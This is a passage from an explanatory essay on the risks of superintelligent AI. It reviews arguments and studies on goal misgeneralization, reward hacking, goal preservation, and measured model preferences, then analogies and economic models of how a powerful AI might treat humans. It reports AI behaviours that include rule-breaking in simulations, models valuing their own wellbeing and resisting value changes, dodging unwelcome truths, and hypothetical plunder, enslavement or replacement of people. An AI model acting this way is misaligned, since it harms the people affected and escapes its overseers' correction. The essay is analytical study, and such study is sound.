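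Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks that goals are harder to get right than beliefs. He argues that when a mind has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and reality "hits back". A wrong goal isn't corrected in this way as long as it leads to good behaviour in the cases that training covers. More training can therefore improve a system's understanding of the world in general, while correcting its goals only in the situations that somebody thought to test.

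Dalrymple thinks this is already happening. He told Alfour that rewards for coding tasks bring out "a cheating personality" in models. This is his opinion from long experience with them, and he presented no controlled experiment. He also has a more specific theory about why Claude behaved ruthlessly in business simulations run by Andon Labs while GPT models played fair. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he blames *inoculation prompting*, a technique Anthropic uses in which developers tell a model during training that it is in a test where breaking the rules is fine. He suspects that the developers unintentionally taught Claude to treat all tests as games.

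Training a model in one narrow area can also change how it behaves in others. In experiments on *emergent misalignment*, models trained to misbehave in one respect misbehaved much more widely. Dalrymple also finds this encouraging, because good conduct might spread in the same way. Alfour gives the experiments almost no weight.

A much more capable successor could inherit something from both stages. It would get human concepts from human text, so it would know what people mean by kindness, and it might pick up some human attitudes, including the wish to survive and to be in charge. Training on reward would give it whatever habits scored well, and perhaps a desire for the score itself. The balance between the two stages could matter a great deal. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without learning from human games, and it acquired no human values. A company that relied more and more on automatic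 scoring would be moving toward that kind of training, even if it started with a model that knew human writing very well.

Models may also help train their successors. Dalrymple wants them to grade their own answers thoughtfully, in place of automatic checks, and thinks this would make them wiser. The method would work well if the first model already had good judgement, but a model without it could approve its own mistakes and pass them on.

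### Keeping goals or changing them

A system capable enough to influence its own training has a reason to protect its current goals. Bostrom argues that if a system's goal is to make paperclips, there will probably be more paperclips if it still has that goal next year. He thinks that for software that can copy itself and move between machines, keeping its goals might matter more than keeping any particular body or memory. This would make it harder to correct a mistake in training after the system has become powerful.

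An agent can have good reasons to change its final goals. Others may refuse to trade with it unless it truly values keeping its promises, so it might adopt that value and let them inspect the change. It might want to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of a goal to save memory, if that part will almost certainly never affect a decision. People also knowingly change their goals, for example when they decide to have a child whom they do not yet care about but expect to love.

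Bostrom's argument also assumes that the system has clear goals to protect. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects the first AI minds to be a mess of badly connected parts that don't all serve a single goal. Such a mind would settle on its goals by resolving its own contradictions, and small details of how it did so could change which goals it ended up with. Yudkowsky adds that many different sets of goals are consistent, so consistency alone would not lead it to the right one.

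Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander to show how this might go wrong. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share track for many stops, and a passenger going to one of those stops can take any of them. After that, the lines split and end up far apart. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and should not steal from the poor, but they would want very different things done with a galaxy. A model might therefore behave well in every situation its developers tested and still reach conclusions that horrify them once it has thought its values through.

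Carlsmith then asks why this would not apply to people. Human minds are messy too, and people's values also change as they reflect. If reflection can lead an AI system to almost any values, it could lead two thoughtful humans to very different ones, and each might regard the other's ideal universe as worthless. Some people would take this as a reason to trust nobody with that much power, but it could also be a sign that the original argument exaggerates how much reflection changes values. Carlsmith leaves the question open, though he thinks many humans would create something much better than a universe of paperclips.

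Dalrymple disagrees with Yudkowsky largely because he believes that there are moral facts and that human culture has evolved to a starting point from which careful reflection leads towards them. If he is right, a model that began with human values would tend to improve morally as it reasoned. Without moral facts, there would be no particular reason to expect this improvement.

### Preferences in present models

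Researchers have begun to test whether current models have anything like stable goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

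They then looked for a set of numbers, or *utilities*, that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μₓ* and a variance *σₓ²*, which is larger when choices involving that outcome are less predictable. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If *x* is one unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

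This worked better in larger models. Large models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the largest these appeared in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

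The results about people raised justified concern. By these calculations, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument, although Mazeika and colleagues did not find any model actively resisting such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force.

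The exchange rates need particular care. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* people from group *X* follows

*U(N) = a × ln(N) + b*

If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. A rate of ten to one requires a difference in *b* of 2.3 when *a* is 1, but only 0.46 when *a* is 0.2. A small *a* means that the model's preferences depend little on how many people are involved. So a slight preference for one country, combined with this weak sensitivity to numbers, can look like a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one.

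Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether the preferences are as orderly as they seem. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. For example, a model that prefers saving a forest to building a museum should not choose the museum when the forest is larger. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's support never fell as the version improved. A perfectly consistent model would score close to 100%. The average across 16 model set-ups was 59.5%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, scored 80.1%.

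Larger models were not reliably better, as the three sizes of GPT-5.4 show:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Giving the models time to reason helped more than making them larger. They did worse on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, perhaps because people disagree more about the first two.

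This is a strict test, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the models' choices did move in the right direction. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare the seven versions with one another, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models could therefore identify the better version, but their choices did not always reflect this when they compared that version with something else.

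Models may acquire orderly preferences in the training that follows text prediction. A version of the model GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text scored 10.1%, while the finished model scored between 70.7% and 79.5%. However, Ajayi and colleagues had to measure the unfinished version in a different way.

Other recent results are closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its remaining choices with 94.4% accuracy, averaged over seven models and four subjects. These were choices from a list, though, and predicting them is different from predicting how a model will act.

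Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to reduce this gap by making models do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten companies and other providers. They use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, so they do not have to settle whether a model feels anything. The models chose shorter versions of a task more often when it was tedious, like alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models preferred questions that called for the sort of text they wrote when left to themselves. They also preferred technical work to real estate.

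The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means they would choose the other question about 86% of the time. A system that learned to seek approval could well behave like this, but the experiment did not test where the tendency came from. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain several of the other preferences, such as the dislike of real estate. If so, developers are already producing preferences they did not choose, though so far these are mostly harmless.

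Wang and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent as models became more capable. This seems to contradict Ajayi and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for circular choices among quite different tasks, so their test could easily miss reversals between nearly identical options. They also ranked models by general ability, while Ajayi and colleagues focused on size. A capable model might have a sensible overall ranking and still choose inconsistently between similar options.

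Even preferences that show up in a model's real choices may not motivate it much. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by using their preferences as an incentive, with no reliable effect. Similarly, a person might always choose chocolate in a survey but not walk across the room to get it. Bostrom's arguments are about agents that pursue their goals through long plans, and a model with such weak preferences may not be that kind of agent.

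### From present models to superintelligence

The experiments do support one part of the case for worry. Developers can end up with a system that has fairly stable preferences nobody chose, and they may need to ask it thousands of questions to find out what those preferences are. This makes it less safe to assume that a superintelligence would want only what its makers intended.

It is much harder to infer what a superintelligence would want. GPT-4o's apparent preference for some lives over others could disappear with a new training method, and so could a newer model's apparent wisdom. Wang and colleagues studied tasks, so their results cannot confirm or refute the exchange rates between people and AI systems. Extrapolating the trends is also unsafe, because researchers disagree about whether even existing models become more consistent as they get larger. Greater consistency could make a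 good system more dependable or a bad one more dangerous.

The theoretical arguments are broader but less detailed. If orthogonality is right, intelligence alone guarantees nothing about a system's goals. If instrumental convergence is right, many long-term goals would give a powerful system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Neither argument gives a probability that training will produce such a goal. They also don't rule out a system that has mostly strange goals but cares a little about people, and even that could matter if the system controlled billions of galaxies.

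## Whether humans would be to them as microbes are to us

Some writers expect a superintelligence to notice people no more than people notice bacteria. If so, it could kill people without being hostile to them, because they were in the way, as road builders kill ants. Yet several writers who make the comparison with bacteria have drawn optimistic conclusions from it.

### Who makes the comparison, and what they conclude

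In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expected machines to turn the inhabited universe into one computer network. The concerns of its "superminds" would be as far above human concerns as ours are above those of bacteria. People could move into the network as software, but he thought they would do badly there, and compared them to someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, they would replace one part of their minds after another until nothing human remained.

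Moravec did not conclude that the superminds would harm anyone. Just as people occasionally think about a particular bacterium under a microscope, a supermind might occasionally think about a particular person, perhaps in enough detail to bring that person to life in a simulation. Moravec thought that superminds would eventually replay all of human history many times. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, he was not worried about robots displacing people because he expected the robots to love them. But a supermind might replay history out of curiosity, as scientists study bacteria, and might reproduce plagues and other suffering as faithfully as happy events.

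In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that machine minds could develop as dramatically as life did between single cells and humans. He made the same point using slime mould on the SETI League website and a bug in Nautilus. He concludes that machines, not people, will come closest to understanding the world. He mentions that they might treat humans as an encumbrance, but he does not infer this from the size of the gap between machine and human minds.

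James Lovelock originated the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, he predicts that electronic beings may exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. He still expected peace, because at first these beings would need organic life to keep the planet cool. That is a better reason to protect forests and plankton than people, who do little to cool the Earth.

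In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock finds it plausible that people will seem like ants to superintelligences within 200 years. The machines could then dispose of people without meaning to. He doubts they would, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and have little reason to fight over a wet planet.

The most careful treatment of this question is fiction. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, two military computers lose interest in war. One, Golem XIV, lectures and talks to scientists, keeping to what they can understand. The other, Honest Annie, stops answering anyone. When terrorists plan to blow up both machines, their brakes jam, then two of them fall ill, and then an explosion kills four. The narrator suspects that Annie was responsible, and that she acted like a person who waves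 away a fly several times before swatting it. Both machines are far more intelligent than people but treat them very differently, so the gap in intelligence alone does not determine how the stronger side behaves.

Comparing people to microbes combines four claims: that superintelligent AI would be vastly more capable than people, that the two could not communicate, that people would have no moral standing, and that the two would have no interests in common. Some of these claims are much more plausible than others.

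### The gap in ability

The claim about ability has the best support. In Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, the writer Sam Harris imagines a machine no cleverer than a team of Stanford researchers but a million times faster. It would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. Lovelock expected a smaller speed advantage in practice. In a passage reprinted by Fisk in *James Lovelock at 100*, he says AI would be about 10,000 times faster than people, who are about 10,000 times faster than plants. At that speed, the minute someone took to ask a question would be equivalent to a week for the machine.

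Neither number is a measurement of a real superintelligence. A fast thinker would still have to wait for cells to grow and rockets to arrive, so its advantage would be smaller whenever it needed an experiment or observation to answer a question.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to ranking bacteria, humans and machines on a single ladder of intelligence. He prefers the biologist David Hillis's circular family tree, which has every living species on the outer rim because all of them have been evolving for equally long. This is a good correction to the idea that bacteria are failed attempts at being human, but it offers little reassurance about how superintelligent AI would treat people. Gorillas have been evolving for as long as humans have, and that has not stopped humans from clearing their forests.

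*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* goes too far the other way by claiming that humans "completely dominate" other animals whenever their interests conflict. This is true of gorillas, less true of rats and mosquitoes, and false if one extends it to microbes. People have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, and bacteria keep evolving resistance to antibiotics. Microbes survive human efforts to eliminate them because they are tiny, numerous and quick to breed. People have none of these advantages, so they would lack this protection in a conflict with a superintelligence.

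### Whether the two sides could communicate

Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't explain a job to them or promise them payment. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing to offer, but she estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. Even a simple deal such as "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides.

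AI systems can already talk to people, and they learned to do it from people's writing. People can also make plans and keep promises, and they would not lose these abilities if something more intelligent appeared. So even if ants fail to communicate because they lack these abilities, that would not show that people face the same obstacle. Grace accepts that people could still end up less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people.

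Lovelock found negotiations between people and his electronic beings almost impossible to imagine, partly because people would seem so slow. Slowness is a poor reason to rule out negotiation. If a plant could write one letter a year, it would be well worth answering. Negotiating with plants is impossible because they have nothing to communicate.

In Lem's story, Golem can model people's minds well enough to predict what they will say long before they say it. A system like that would almost certainly notice what people wanted. If it ignored them, it would do so knowingly, unlike a person who steps on an ant without noticing.

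### Whether people could understand its goals

A beginner who loses to a chess program cannot follow its moves but knows that it is playing for checkmate. Similarly, a superintelligence's plans could be baffling even if its goal could be stated in one sentence. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence could have a goal that simple. It is harder to say whether it could have a goal that people could not understand at all.

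The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human understanding has limits of this kind. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys can grasp things rats cannot, and people can grasp things monkeys cannot. Human minds evolved too, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to grasp everything. His main candidate for something they cannot grasp is the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

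The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, and argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain. A basic computer can run any program that a better one can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch believes that human minds are universal in a similar way. In his view, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with notes and computers.

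McGinn's examples are weaker than they look, because rats and monkeys do not explain anything to each other. People may have crossed a threshold that other animals have not, beyond which no subject is closed to a mind. Deutsch's argument also has a gap, because someone could carry out every step of a program with pencil and paper and still have no idea what the program was for.

The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems to. Suppose Deutsch is right, and Harris's fast machine spends a week working out what it ultimately wants. A person would need 20,000 years to follow all of that reasoning. The machine could summarise it, but people would have to trust the summary to be honest, and even an honest one might not help much. Lem's narrator points out that alchemists given quantum mechanics would have built neither bombs nor reactors, because they lacked all the developments in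 between.

Allowing only goals that people understand also has a drawback. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are "aligned" with ants, meaning that they do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. These humans build bridges and defend the colony, but they never take up science, because no ant could think of asking for it. People who limited a superintelligence to their own ideas might be giving up something just as valuable. But if they let it go beyond those ideas, they might be unable to tell a wonderful project from a terrible one.

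### Whether people would count

Microbes almost certainly have no welfare. They have no nervous system and, as far as anyone can tell, cannot suffer. People can suffer and enjoy their lives, and they still could if something far more intelligent existed. A two-year-old's toothache matters even though the dentist is much more intelligent. A superintelligence that cared about welfare would have a reason to care about people, even if some digital minds turned out to matter more.

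The claim that people would have no moral standing is therefore false, but a superintelligence could know that people suffer and still not care. If it had learned from human writing, though, it would have many descriptions of human pain, and nobody has ever had such information about bacteria.

People also made the systems, but that does not guarantee that the systems will treat them well. Humans descend from single-celled organisms and do not spare bacteria for that reason. The important difference is that people, unlike microbes, can try to choose what their successors will care about.

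### How people treat microbes

People ignore nearly all microbes. They use some, such as the yeast in bread, and drug companies engineer others to make insulin. People kill many more without thinking whenever they clean a kitchen. They have waged determined campaigns against a few, such as smallpox (strictly a virus), which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Even then, laboratories in the United States and Russia kept samples to study.

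People treat microbes according to how the microbes affect them, without considering what would be good for the microbes. *E. coli* lives unnoticed in most people's guts, but doctors try to kill it when it infects someone's blood. If a superintelligence saw people in this way, it would treat them according to how they affected its plans, and their treatment could change abruptly when those plans did.

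Indifference has nevertheless left microbes plenty of room. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon different groups of living things contain:

| Group | Carbon (billions of tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Bacteria outweigh humans more than a thousand times over, so a dominant species need not displace simpler organisms. But Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild mammals is about a sixth of what it was before the great extinctions of large mammals, which began around 50,000 years ago. Human hunting contributed to those extinctions.

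Bacteria and wild mammals fared so differently mainly because of where they live and what they need. Most bacteria live deep underground, where people want very little. Wild mammals need land that people want for farms, and people also eat them. Whether humans could coexist with a superintelligence as bacteria do with humans therefore depends largely on whether it would want the matter and energy people need.

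Stock thinks it would not. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber says in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* that most resources lie in space and that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Even if both are right about where most resources are, they could be wrong about what would happen to the Earth. The first superintelligences would start on Earth, where data centres already compete with towns for electricity and water. Later, the solar collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could leave the Earth in the dark. The builders would give up very little energy by letting enough sunlight through, but they would need some reason to do it.

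### Gorillas, chickens, conquered peoples and pets

People have suggested many other comparisons, and the choice depends heavily on what one thinks the stronger side would want.

| Comparison | What the stronger side wants | What happens to the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | The land they live on | They survive where people leave or protect the forest |
| Factory-farmed animals | Their bodies | They multiply, and most live badly |
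| Conquered peoples | Land, labour and obedience | Many die, and the survivors live under someone else's laws |
| Pets | Company | Many live comfortably, but their owners decide nearly everything |
| A baby with its mother | The baby's wellbeing | It thrives, and gets its way in small things |

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019) to mean the question of whether people could keep control in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Such machines could harm people without malice, just as farmers who want land can clear a forest without having any feelings about the gorillas, which cannot stop them.

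Factory farming shows that being useful to a more powerful species can be worse than being irrelevant to it. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that livestock outweigh wild mammals about fourteen to one, but few people would want to live as livestock do. The comparison applies to AI only if using people's bodies or minds were the most efficient way for it to get something. A superintelligence would have little need for human muscle, though it might use people as experimental subjects.

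Unlike microbes, conquered peoples could suffer and say what they wanted, and their conquerors knew it. The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. People's ability to talk to AI systems therefore shows that an agreement is possible, but not that the stronger side would keep it. But the conquerors were human too. They needed farmland and often wanted glory, which might not be true of an AI system.

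The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh thinks fears of domination project human traits like these onto machines. He suggests that a very high intelligence might be kind and peaceful. But he counts the ability to see other points of view and an aversion to needless suffering as signs of intelligence, so his conclusion follows partly from his definition. His warning about projection is a reasonable response to fears of conquest, but it doesn't address the kind of harm done to the gorillas, who lost their forests to people with no wish to dominate them.

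Lovelock recommended that people think of themselves as much-loved pets. This assumes that a superintelligence would be fond of people, but people have altered even the animals they are fond of. They turned wolves into dogs by choosing which ones could breed, and some breeds now have trouble breathing. A superintelligence that enjoyed human company might likewise alter people to make them easier to keep.

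### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposes building AI that would relate to humans as a mother does to her baby. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He expects superintelligent systems to want to survive and gain more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he therefore wants companies to give them "maternal instincts", so that they would protect people even after people could no longer control them. He told Fortune that a baby and its mother is the only example he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

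A weaker creature can sometimes influence a stronger one, as a baby does when its cry brings its mother. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that must get into a cat to reproduce sexually, makes infected rats less afraid of cats. Both the baby and the parasite succeed because something in the stronger creature's brain responds to them. Mothers respond to crying because those who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such history, so their developers would have to produce a similar response to humans through training, which might teach a system only to act as if it cared.

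Motherly care also has features that people might not want to copy. Mothers usually care most about their own children, so it would matter whom the system regarded as its child. Mothers constantly overrule their babies, for good reasons, and babies have no say in where the family lives. Babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas under Hinton's proposal people might remain dependent forever. If the proposal worked, people would be treated kindly but disempowered. That would be far better than extinction, and anyone who agrees with Hinton that lasting control is impossible may think it the best outcome available.

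Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, reverses the roles and thinks of AI systems as humanity's children. He asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing. When an interviewer in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* asks whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he replies, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Like Hinton, Sutton rejects permanent control, but he is willing to let the machines inherit the world, whereas Hinton wants them to look after people.

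### What an analogy can establish

One real case is enough to show that a kind of relationship is possible. Mothers and infants show that a more intelligent being can devote itself to a helpless one, and humans and gorillas show that a species can lose its home to another that bears it no ill will.

Adding up cases does not give a probability, because people choose which cases to count. The cases are also less independent than they look, because nearly all come from one planet and in most the stronger side is human. In none of them did the weaker side deliberately design the stronger one and have the chance to test it first.

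An analogy is stronger evidence when the cause of the original outcome is known and would also be present with AI. Gorillas lost land because people had a use for it, and instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that a powerful AI system would have a use for almost any land. That part of the comparison applies fairly well, unless the system also cares about the people living there. Peaceful coexistence with microbes is a poor guide, because bacteria survive alongside people for two reasons that don't apply to humans: most of them live where people want nothing, and they breed too fast to wipe out. Hinton's comparison depends on an instinct that mothers evolved and that developers do not yet know how to build into a machine.

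## Whether AI systems would have a use for humans or a reason to bargain with them

An AI system with no maternal instincts, and no concern for people at all, might still keep them alive for its own benefit. It might want things they produce, or expect to lose less by settling with them than by fighting them. It might also worry about how someone more powerful would react if it killed them.

### Comparative advantage

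Two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Economists explain this with *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other things to produce that good than the other party does. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend a day making chips or refining zinc.

| | Chips in a day | Zinc in a day |
|---|---|---|
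| AI system | 100 | 50 kg |
| Person | 1 | 10 kg |

If an AI system can make 100 chips or refine 50 kg of zinc in a day, and a person can make one chip or refine 10 kg, the AI gives up 20 chips to refine 10 kg of zinc, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades 10 chips for 10 kg of her zinc, it saves 10 chips, and she ends the day with 10 chips instead of one.

This shows that the AI system would buy her zinc at some price, but not that she could live on the proceeds. Suppose the land and energy that feed, house and warm her for a day could instead power machines that make 30 chips or refine 15 kg of zinc. Her day's zinc is worth at most 20 chips to the AI system, because it could refine the same amount itself by making 20 fewer chips. Even if she worked for nothing, keeping her alive would leave it 10 chips worse off. She still has a comparative advantage in zinc, but it doesn't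 earn her enough to live on.

Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Once farmers had tractors, a horse's work was often worth less than its feed and pasture, even though horses could pull ploughs as well as before.

In the textbook version of comparative advantage, England and Portugal trade cloth for wine, and the theory assumes that neither will take the other's land. If the person in the example owns her land and the AI system respects her ownership, she can grow her own food whatever the price of zinc. Restrepo's argument that wages would hold up has a similar condition, since his workers need somewhere to produce for themselves. Survival therefore depends heavily on property rights, and comparative advantage gives a powerful AI system no reason to respect them.

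### A ruler that gains from its subjects

Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi (not the Thompson who criticised Restrepo), thinks self-interest could restrain even an AI system that nobody can punish. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, he imagines a system that puts no weight on human welfare and wants zinc for paperclips, then removes people's protections one at a time.

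At first, governments can still punish theft by cutting off the system's electricity or computing. The system therefore pays for its zinc, as long as people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Thompson then assumes that the system is too strong to punish but that people can move to a rival system's territory. If it takes everything, they move away and it has less to take next year. It may therefore prefer to "skim" some of the zinc and leave people enough that they stay.

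In the next case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in how much its people produce. People have little reason to work if the ruler takes everything they produce, so a ruler who plans to stay will take only part of it as tax.

Suppose the AI system can seize *S* in the first period, after which people produce little and it can seize only *s* in each later period. Alternatively, it can collect a tax of *T* in every period. Its patience is *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values something next period compared with the same thing now. It prefers to tax if

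*T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)*

which is the same as

*δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)*

When *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the system taxes people if *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

Thompson also considers a system that gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the system wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. He takes this idea from research on how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits. This arrangement also requires some patience from the system, because it pays now and receives the zinc later.

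Several safety researchers have suggested building AI systems that care only about the near future, since these should have less reason to gather power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted system that had power anyway would take everything from people at once. This is a fair warning about systems already in control, but the researchers propose short-sightedness to stop systems from taking control, and Thompson's model begins after that point.

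### Whether people would go on producing anything it wants

Thompson lets his all-powerful system trade, tax or steal, but not replace people with machines. In a footnote, he defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that the system's processing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for producing zinc. As the chip example shows, he leaves out what else the system could do with the land and energy people use.

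Adding replacement to the model changes the result. Suppose that the system could seize the 100, spend 500 on machines, and get 60 from the same land in every later period. The total value of each policy would then be:

| Patience (*δ*) | Seize everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **110** | 80 | −340 |
| 0.9 | 190 | **400** | 140 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | **5,540** |

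In Thompson's model, a long time horizon protects people, because an impatient system plunders them while a fairly patient one taxes them. But a very patient system replaces them, because it is willing to pay for machines that take a long time to earn back their cost. In this example, the system switches from taxing people to replacing them at a *δ* of about 0.96.

The outcome depends on whether machines could eventually get more from the land than the system collects in tax. If they could get only 35 in each period, replacing people would not be worthwhile, however patient the system was. People have an advantage today because a human brain runs on about 20 watts. But crops store only about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% of it into electricity, so a field that feeds people could supply machines with far more energy. A superintelligence would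 presumably also design better machines than today's.

Withholding work is also a weaker threat against a ruler with complete control, who could force people to produce more, than against a bandit who can take only what they have already made. Thompson accepts that an AI system with such control might enslave people. He argues that a patient slave-owner would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if this increased what they produced over time. Human slave-owners had the same incentive, and many of them whipped people because they thought it increased output. The incentive also gives an owner no reason to care for anyone too old or ill to work.

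Thompson briefly discusses a system that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting their air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

### The parable of the bees

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant before they know how to tame one. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* responds with a parable about bees. In 10,000 BC, a group of learned bees worries that humans will one day become powerful enough to wipe out bees. Humans do become that powerful, but they also discover pollination, which gives them a selfish reason to keep bees alive and even to protect them.

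The essay describes a similar arrangement between gelada monkeys and Ethiopian wolves. The monkeys let the wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves find more rodents near the monkeys and drive off other predators, so both species do better when the wolves leave the young monkeys alone.

An AI system might have a use for people. If it wanted a rare orchid, it could build robots to search the world, pay people to search, or find the plants itself and pay people to dig them up. Even if it had no present use for people, it might keep them in case they became useful later. The essay accepts that this could amount to farming people, but notes that domestication has not obviously been a catastrophe for Bengal cats.

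Farmers keep bees because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate most crops. If a small drone could do it for less, farmers would have no commercial reason to keep hives. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point about human workers, who might be replaced by drones that need no wages.

The parable argues that greater capability should not change the odds, because it makes both cooperation and extermination easier. But greater capability also makes it easier to build substitutes for people, which reduces the value of cooperating with them but not the value of their land. Their possible future usefulness also gives people little protection, because an AI system could keep just a few thousand of them, or perhaps only detailed records.

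### Settling instead of fighting

Even if AI systems had no use for people, attacking them could still be dangerous. Matthew Barnett, of the AI training start-up Mechanize, argues that an AI system with different goals would be more likely to negotiate with people than to exterminate them, because war wastes resources that the two sides could have divided. If AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%.

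Different values alone do not explain wars, because people who want different things can still trade, as shoppers and grocers do. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that simple economic models treat people as entirely "misaligned" with one another.

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of this argument in 1995. Suppose an AI system would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would get everything. Measuring each side's cost of fighting as a fraction of everything at stake, both sides prefer a settlement to war if

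*(1 − p) − people's cost ≤ people's share ≤ (1 − p) + AI's cost*

If the AI system has a 90% chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of what is at stake by fighting, any deal that gives people between 5% and 15% of it is better for both than war.

By the same formula, the most that people could get from a bargain shrinks as the AI system grows stronger. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI, describes a system that is 99.9% sure of winning and offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the risk of losing. On Armstrong and Sandberg's highest count, that would be about four million galaxies, much better for people than extinction. But if the system became certain of winning without any losses, this maximum would fall to zero.

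A tiny share could also be too small to keep people alive before the AI system expands beyond Earth. Even if all 8 billion people lived as densely as the population of Bangladesh, they would take up 4–5% of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third. A 0.1% share would be far too little while the AI system has only the Earth's resources. People would need a much larger share at the start, when land and energy are scarcest, or would need some other way to survive until the AI system reached other galaxies.

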